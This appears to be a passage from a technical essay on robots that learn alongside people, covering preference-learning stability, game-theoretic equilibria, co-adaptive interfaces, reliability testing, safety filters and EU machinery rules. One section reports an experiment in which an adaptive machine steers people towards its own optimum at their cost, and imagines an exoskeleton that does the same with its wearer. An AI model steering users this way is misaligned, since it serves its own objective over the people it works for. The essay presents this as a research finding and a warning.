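The robot with the table could measure its error. A robot that learns what a person prefers has no such measurement, and has to infer the preference from what the person does. For example, someone might push a robot arm away from a pitcher to teach it to carry cups further from pitchers. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, analyse this kind of learning with a Lyapunov function. Let θ be the robot's estimate of the preferences, θ* their true values, and e = θ* − θ the error. A push produces an update g, which the robot scales by a learning rate α:

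θ(next) = θ + αg.

With V = |e|², the update changes V by

|e − αg|² − |e|² = α²|g|² − 2α e·g,

where e·g is larger the more closely the update points towards the true preferences. The error therefore shrinks exactly when

α|g|² < 2 e·g.

With a single preference, this means the update must go in the right direction and cover less than twice the error, the same limit as for the table. Suppose the person wants the cup 10 centimetres further from the pitcher than the robot estimates. A push that moves the estimate by 15 centimetres reduces the error to 5, on the other side, while a push of 25 increases it to 15. If the person keeps overcorrecting in the same proportion, the arm swings between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

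Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that satisfy the condition a basin of attraction. It is a set of human inputs, unlike the region of attraction defined earlier, which is a set of starting states. In the example, the basin contains every push that moves the estimate by between 0 and 20 centimetres. Halving α would keep pushes up to twice as hard within the basin, but the robot would learn less from gentle pushes.

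Mehta and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient for global asymptotic stability, but that claim is too strong. Updates that start at 2.5 centimetres and halve each time would satisfy the condition, yet they would add up to only 5 centimetres and leave half of a 10-centimetre error in place. The condition also leaves out how the person's next push depends on the robot's last movement.

The condition is also hard to use in practice because it contains θ*, which the robot does not know. StROL therefore uses it only before the robot meets anyone. The designer supplies a prior (a list of likely preferences with their probabilities) and a model of how people push, including random mistakes. The program samples preferences and pushes from these to train a neural network that adds a correction to the original update. Each term in the training loss is the squared error after an update minus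 the squared error before it. Training therefore minimises the average error after one update for the people the designer modelled, but a low average doesn't mean that every push satisfies the condition.

In simulation, StROL's performance depended heavily on the prior and the model. One test had a robot car infer the driving style of 250 simulated drivers, and the other had 100 simulated people correct a robot arm. When the simulated people resembled those in training, StROL did significantly better than the older learning rules. With noisier and more biased drivers, its advantage over plain gradient learning was no longer significant (p = 0.051). In the arm test, StROL kept its advantage as people's pushes became more random, but lost it when their preferences came from a different prior.

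Mehta and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real Franka arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. People spent significantly less time correcting the arm with StROL than with two older rules designed to filter out accidental pushes, and the arm's final path was closer to the ideal one. Some people using the older rules gave up after a few corrections. The results are encouraging, especially because the prior did not include the third task. But the arm had demonstrated the ideal motion before each task, so people were teaching preferences the researchers had chosen for them.

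Making learning more stable can make the robot harder to teach. Mehta and colleagues warn that an unlimited correction could override the person and force the robot's estimate of that person's preferences towards the expected ones. If the person had an unusual preference, the robot would then settle confidently on the wrong one. They therefore limit the correction to the size of the original update, so it can cancel what the robot learns from a push but cannot reverse it.

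### Where the pair settles

When the partners' costs differ, they can settle at different equilibria. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one partner leads, choosing its action by taking the other's response into account. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden tested which of these equilibria people reach with a machine that learns.

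In each of the three experiments, 20 participants moved a mouse, or a finger on a touchscreen, to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on their action h and on a machine's action m, which they could not see. In the first experiment, the machine's cost was ½m² − hm + h², so its best response was always m = h.

A simpler cost for the person than the one in the experiments is enough to show the possible outcomes. With ½(h + 1)² + ½(m − 3)², they are:

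| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | −1 | 3 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | −1 | −1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the first experiment the machine followed the gradient of its cost at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed people ended near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest they ended near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, which was better for them, although they did not know that another agent was involved. A slow machine hardly reacts while a person tries different positions, so the person finds the best h for a fixed m. A fast machine keeps m equal to h, so the person sees on the bar the cost of changing both together. Chasnov and colleagues point out that two gradient learners would not have behaved this way, because changing their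 speeds does not move their resting points.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift with groups of 30 people recruited online. When the display showed the cost of nearby positions as well as the current one, the outcome moved back towards Nash. This is probably because the display calculated those costs with the machine's action held fixed, leaving out the machine's reaction. The information a robot shows its user can therefore change where the two settle, even if the learning rule stays the same.

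In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it and used that estimate to choose its best policy. The person adjusted in turn, and over several rounds the outcome improved for the person and worsened for the machine, despite the machine's better model of the person.

In the third experiment, the machine responded with m = Lh and ran trials in pairs, with a slightly different L in each trial of a pair. It then compared its costs in the two trials and moved L in the direction that lowered its cost. After repeated adjustments, its cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, and people's costs had risen. In the simplified example, the machine would lower L from 1 to ⅓. The person's best response to m = h/3 is h = 0, which is the machine's optimum, and the person's cost rises from 4 to 5.

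The people in this experiment made the bar about as small as the machine's policy allowed, and the machine did not need any information about what they were trying to minimise. An exoskeleton could in principle do the same if it were designed only to minimise battery use. It would try two levels of assistance, keep the one that used less power, and repeat. The wearer would adapt and the motion would become steady, but the wearer would be doing more of the work, so convergence is not evidence that the robot serves the person.

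These were simple games in which people controlled one number and researchers assigned the penalty, so they don't show how easily a robot could steer people who have goals of their own. People also settle for poor outcomes when no machine is involved. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play a physical version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both do better if they cooperate. The pairs mostly ended at the Nash equilibrium, but people who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

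### Interfaces that learn with their users

The best evidence from a working device comes from a muscle-controlled cursor. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, treats the user and the decoder, the program that turns muscle signals into cursor movement, as two gradient learners. In the simplest version the target is at 1, the user produces muscle activity E, and the decoder multiplies it by D. The costs are

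user: (1 − DE)² + λE²,  decoder: (1 − DE)² + λD²,

where λ is a penalty on effort.

With no penalty, the two learning rates add, as they did for the table. Near D = E = 1, the cursor error shrinks to zero only if the sum of the rates is below 1, so two learners with rates of 0.6 would diverge. With λ = 0.25, the same two learners converge, and with λ = 0.5, learners converge as long as each rate is below 1. But the penalty leaves a permanent error. The cursor stops three quarters of the way to the target when λ is 0.25, and halfway when it is 0.5. Leakage had a similar drawback for the forearm.

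Madduri tested the approach on 14 people, who used their forearm muscles to make the cursor follow a moving target in five-minute trials. According to the telecom company Orange, the decoder recalibrated every 20 seconds. People tracked the target less well throughout with a fast decoder than with a slow one, and changed their own muscle patterns less. The fast decoder seems to have disrupted the users' learning as well as its own.

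This agrees with the model's general prediction but doesn't test the stability limit. Tracking got worse without becoming unstable, and Madduri couldn't estimate a user's learning rate beforehand, so it's unknown how close the pairs were to the limit. A fast decoder also depends more on the latest few seconds of noisy data, which could make it perform worse even for a user who had stopped learning.

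A fast machine helped people in the bar game, but a fast decoder hindered them here. The fastest machine in the bar game always responded to a given h in the same way, so people could learn the result of each position. A fast decoder keeps changing what each muscle contraction does, so what the user has just learned may soon be wrong.

In the cursor study, changing the penalty on the decoder's effort also changed how hard users worked, but had no significant effect on how much their tracking improved. Someone monitoring only the tracking error would have missed the change in users' effort. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and that Burden, one of its two senior authors, is planning projects to apply the research to exoskeletons and wearable devices.

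*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* notes that when a person and a decoder both adapt, it may be unclear which of them drove the improvement, or whether they did better together than one learner would have alone. An experimenter can freeze the decoder to find out, but has no equivalent way to stop the person from learning.

### Matching a learning rate that nobody knows

A designer who knew the user's learning rate could set the robot's learning rate to suit it, but the user's rate is hard to measure and probably changes. In Madduri's study, people's muscle patterns changed less within each trial as the session went on, either because they were learning more slowly or because they had less left to learn. The model assumes constant rates, so a decoder tuned to a beginner might not suit the same person an hour later.

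*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a wrist robot that infers the wearer's cost function during use. Twenty people tried it, and in the representative case reported, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds. The wearer may still be adapting to the assistance at that point, so the estimate could reflect how they currently behave with this robot more than what they want.

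Work on brain implants favours slow, continuous change. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review, reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments let people develop skill much as they would with a fixed decoder. Inverse reported on an experiment in which a participant who had to start afresh each day sometimes needed hours to regain control. When the researchers stopped resetting the device, control improved over many days. They found it best to update the algorithm about once every 10 seconds, so that the brain could keep up.

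Such figures depend on the device and the task, and general theory doesn't replace them. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* proposes a "law" that co-adaptation does not, on average, reduce the information an interface carries about the user's intention. The law holds only "under effective learning conditions", so a designer still has to establish that those conditions hold. They don't hold when two partners keep overcorrecting each other.

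Robots can also learn different things at different speeds. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (2026) gives the example of a robot that adjusts its grip pressure continuously but waits until the end of the day to update its map of obstacles. The map stays stable during the day so that the person can learn it.

An overnight update can still correct an error that the wearer has already corrected. Suppose an exoskeleton lifts the wearer's hand 10 centimetres too high all morning. The wearer learns to compensate fully by noon, so the hand is at the right height all afternoon. The day's average error is 5 centimetres, and the robot lowers its lift by that amount overnight. The next morning the wearer still compensates by 10 centimetres, so the hand ends up 5 centimetres too low. If the robot used only the afternoon's data, it would avoid this, but it would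 find no error to correct, and the wearer would have to keep compensating.

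## What it would take to call such a robot reliable

Engineers can quantify a robot's reliability by estimating its failure rate under stated conditions. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). For a robot among people, the most important rate is that of dangerous failures, which are those that could injure someone.

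Suppose a manufacturer aims for at most one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year has about a 0.2 per cent chance of a dangerous failure in that time, and 100,000 such robots would have about 200 dangerous failures a year. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, class this rate as moderate. They use "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in ten million hours, which designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls have traditionally had to meet.

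### From a stability proof to a failure rate

A stability proof does not give a failure rate, λ. To claim from it that a robot is reliable, an engineer has to argue that the theorem is correct, that its assumptions hold for this robot in this home or factory and will continue to hold, and that stability is what the person needs.

The theorem is the easiest part to check because anyone can read it, but some published proofs contain mistakes. For example, Cirrincione and Fagiolini's printed bound used an average where it needed a maximum.

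Engineers can check some of the assumptions before installation, such as those about the motor's lag and top speed, but the stiffness of a future user's arm is harder to measure. Good behaviour is also only weak evidence that the assumptions hold. Matsuno and Cheah's arm followed its figure of eight well with a setting that almost certainly did not meet their theorem's condition.

Assumptions that hold on the first day can fail later as gears wear, loads change and the robot learns. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) argues that such failures tend to happen together, because a person who adapts to the robot disrupts several safeguards at once. Suppose a wearable robot has a policy trained on demonstrations and a statistical safety check calibrated on past data, and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would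 be wrong one time in 10,000. If the same change in the wearer's gait causes both errors, both could be wrong one time in 100.

Stability is also only part of what people need, and a proof that the tracking error goes to zero doesn't establish the rest. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats stability as one of several aspects of safety, alongside limits on the size of contact forces and how fast they change. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) adds that people feel safe when a robot is comfortable and predictable and leaves them some sense of control.

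Even a small chance that the theorem's assumptions fail can make the fleet miss its target. If they fail in one home in 100, and a robot in such a home has a dangerous failure every 1,000 hours on average, the fleet averages ten dangerous failures per million hours. That is ten times the target, even if the robots in all the other homes never fail. The proof is still useful because it shows engineers which assumptions to measure and monitor.

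### What failure-free hours can show

Testing measures the failure rate directly. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of N hours without a failure is e^(−λN), which is about 5 per cent when λN is 3. After N failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. To claim less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the engineer needs 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one robot or about four months for 1,000 robots running day and night.

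Testing is an impractical way to show that a system is ultrareliable, because failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take over a million years on average to appear with one test system, and 114 years with 10,000 of them.

Pooling the hours of many robots assumes that the failure rate is constant, and learning can break that assumption. In the earlier example of a forearm under a steady push, the gain drifts until the arm becomes unstable, which takes about 3,250 hours with a push of 0.01. A thousand such arms could each run for 3,000 hours, a total of 3 million hours, without a failure, and then all start to swing about ten days later.

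Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability changes over time, engineers have to test the system at each age of interest, which takes even longer. A designer could avoid the problem by resetting the gain every night, so that each day resembles the days already tested, but the robot would then lose what it had learned.

The tests also have to include the situations that cause failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of successes may only mean that the test procedure never produces the inputs on which the software fails. Three million hours of healthy adults walking in an exoskeleton on level floors would be weak evidence that it is reliable on wet stairs. Failures may also be correlated, for instance because every robot runs the same software in similar rooms. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically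 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

If a failure occurs, engineers will want to fix the fault and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites Littlewood and Wright's result that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With one failure, the 95 per cent bound becomes about 4.7/N, so the robots need 4.7 million hours in total. By this simple bound, keeping the record is stricter than restarting only if the failure came early. After a failure at half a million hours, the robots need 4.2 million more hours, compared with 3 million if the count restarts. After a failure at 2.5 million hours, they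 need only 2.2 million more.

Even if a system keeps improving at a predictable rate, it may take too long to become reliable enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the one-in-a-billion target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. The same difficulty applies to a robot whose failure rate falls as it learns, because it has the fewest chances to learn from its rarest failures.

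### Evidence from an earlier version

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software, and that frequent updates can make the necessary testing infeasible. On a strict reading, each time a robot with live learning updates, its earlier tests stop counting as evidence of its reliability. To keep using some of that evidence, engineers need an argument that the new version is no worse than the old one.

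Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much such arguments are worth for self-driving cars. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and calculate the result for the least favourable probabilities consistent with those beliefs. The target in the table is to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The "design goal" is a death rate 100 times lower. For the updates, the assessors start 90 per cent confident that the old version met the design goal, and that version has already driven 69 million miles without a death.

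| Belief before the test | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| None (the 3/N rule) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the car meets the design goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that it does | 476 million |
| Update, certain to be no worse than the old version | 0 more |
| Update, 99% confident that it is no worse | 19 million more |
| Update, 80% confident that it is no worse | 170 million more |

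Good evidence about the design can thus cut the testing to a quarter. For a robot with a target of one dangerous failure per million hours, the same formula gives about 755,000 hours instead of 3 million. But even a small doubt about an update adds to the testing. If the assessors have only 80 per cent confidence in the update, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because they had 90 per cent confidence in the old design itself and have only a comparison to support the new one.

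At 80 per cent confidence, a longer record for the old version at first reduces the number of new miles needed, but eventually increases it without limit. This is because an extremely long record is evidence that the old version was nearly perfect, which makes it more plausible that the new one is worse.

Doubts about a robot's reliability accumulate if it keeps learning while in use. Suppose a robot updates itself every night, and each morning its engineers are 99 per cent confident that the update did no harm. If the risks are independent, after 100 nights they can be only 37 per cent confident that none of the updates made the robot worse. It is also hard to see how they could justify 99 per cent confidence each morning without a fresh test.

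*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes adding up the risks across the many rounds in which a robot improves itself. If the chance of a violation is at most one in 100,000 in each round, it is at most 1 per cent over 1,000 rounds, whether or not the rounds are independent. However, each limit has to hold for the robot as it is in that round, so it cannot come from estimates based on obsolete models. The paper also recommends keeping the results a robot learns from separate from those its assessors use, because a robot that has trained on a test will tend to pass it.

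A change of surroundings raises the same problem as an update. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, assuming 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave changes to the vehicle's own software to future work. When a robot moves to a new home and keeps learning there, its surroundings and its software change at the same time.

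Manufacturers can also start with a smaller claim about reliability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying an aircraft type requires confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when more aircraft are flying. This approach would suit robots with fixed software better than robots that keep learning.

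### Overriding the learner

The usual way to avoid testing every version of a learner is to add a simpler part that does not learn and can overrule it. This part can be a fallback controller, which takes over completely when the robot nears a limit, or a safety filter, which changes the learner's command only as much as safety requires. According to *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, deployed systems use filters based on barrier functions, but not learned policies with a proven stability bound.

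The forearm near upright can show how a filter works. Its motor supplies at most 1.2 units, and the filter has to keep the lean x from exceeding 1. For leans to one side, it allows the learner any command that satisfies

u ≤ 1 − 2x,

and otherwise applies the limit itself. Because dx/dt = x + u, this gives dx/dt ≤ 1 − x, so the lean grows more slowly as it nears 1 and never passes it. The proof holds whatever the learner has learned, because the filter sees only its command.

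However, the filter depends on its own model. Suppose a heavier weight in the hand changes the plant to dx/dt = 1.5x + u. Once the lean reaches 0.8, the motor can't bring the arm back even at full strength, but the filter still lets it lean further. If the learner stops pushing back, the arm falls even though the filter is working as designed. A designer who allowed for the heavier weight would have to keep the lean below 0.8 at all times, which restricts what the learner can do with ordinary loads.

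A filter greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the learner gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours, and the filter misses one in 10,000 of these. Dangerous failures then happen once per million hours. Showing that the filter is this good takes about 30,000 dangerous commands without a miss. Engineers can produce these on purpose, which takes 500 hours at one a minute. Zhao and colleagues also note that such a safety subsystem can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods, which is one source of the strong prior confidence in their table.

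The result depends on how often the learner needs correcting and what kinds of mistakes it makes. If learning made it give a dangerous command every hour, the same filter would allow 100 dangerous failures per million hours. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the learning part of a vehicle changes, the failures its safety subsystem has to handle also change. The engineers' 30,000 test commands may therefore stop being representative. Counting how often the filter steps in during use would at least show whether the learner needs correcting more often.

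The learner and the filter may also fail together. If both read the same joint sensor, and that sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, the robot has ten dangerous failures per million hours, however good the filter's program is. Separate sensors help, but separate programs are less of a safeguard than they seem. Butler and Finelli find no good reason to assume that programs written by different teams fail independently.

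A filter protects people only from dangers its designers have listed. For example, a filter that limits joint angles does not limit force. Zhang and colleagues describe filters that also limit contact force, but these need a reliable measurement or estimate of that force.

### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest fallback is to cut the power. This works for an industrial arm whose brakes lock without power, but a humanoid would fall over. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms tips over from upright, its head is moving at about 7 metres per second when it reaches the floor. The body then has about 500 joules of energy, while the energy tanks described earlier hold a few joules at most.

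An exoskeleton has a smaller version of this problem. If the power fails while its motor is supplying 10 newton metres to help the wearer hold a load, the wearer suddenly has to take the whole load. Keeping the motor at its last torque could be worse if the wearer is trying to pull free. The fallback therefore has to be a controlled movement, such as lowering the arm or sinking into a crouch, which requires working sensors, motors and a reserve of power. For a balancing robot, the fallback is itself a stabilising controller that depends on assumptions about the floor and the load.

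### Rules for machines that change after sale

The main law for such robots in the European Union will be the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation 2023/1230. It replaces a directive from 2006. IBF Solutions reports that a correction moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027.

The regulation covers several of the problems that stability theory describes. A machine's parameters must not change uncontrollably if this could be hazardous. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings in a hazardous way, even while the machine is learning. Setting such limits resembles projection, and raises the same question of how the manufacturer knows that the permitted range is safe.

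Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The machines must record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. Limiting a robot's movement space does not limit how hard it presses, so manufacturers have to deal with contact forces separately. The requirements for control systems do not set a maximum failure rate.

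Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. The regulation's preamble excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a neural network that engineers trained and then froze.

The answer matters because an outside body must assess certain machines before sale. The European Parliament lists six categories of these machines, two of which cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A robot that learns its task while a conventional filter keeps people safe would apparently fall outside both. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason as well as a technical one to keep learning out of the safety functions.

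A change after sale requires a new assessment if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for significant new protective measures. The original risk assessment has to cover the updates and changes in behaviour that the manufacturer foresees. A manufacturer who plans for live learning therefore has to argue once, before sale, that everything the robot may learn is safe. Inspectors can check this argument if the robot adjusts a gain within fixed limits. If it adjusts thousands of weights, the argument would probably have to depend on a filter.

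These rules are still changing. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, but EUROGIP reports that harmonised standards on AI in machinery are not yet available.

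International standards are more specific about contact than about learning. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards* reports that the revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, which limits force and pressure on each part of a person's body. *Enabling human–robot teaming through haptic feedback* (Jafari, Zafar and Sanfilippo, 2026) finds this guidance less explicit for continuous contact, such as carrying a load together or rehabilitation. It also finds no mature standards for robots that use AI to adapt the signals they give people through touch.

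BSI points out that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves about. A working group is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively. ISO lists it as a committee draft and defines these robots as ones that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta, a company in the working group, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

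The Machinery Regulation already requires that a power failure not create a hazard and that an emergency stop not add new risks. It permits a stop that leaves the motors powered, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A balancing robot could therefore stop by standing still or crouching, but its manufacturer would still have to ensure that it doesn't create a hazard when its battery runs out.

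ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out exoskeletons and household robots. For robots outside industry, ISO refers manufacturers to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.
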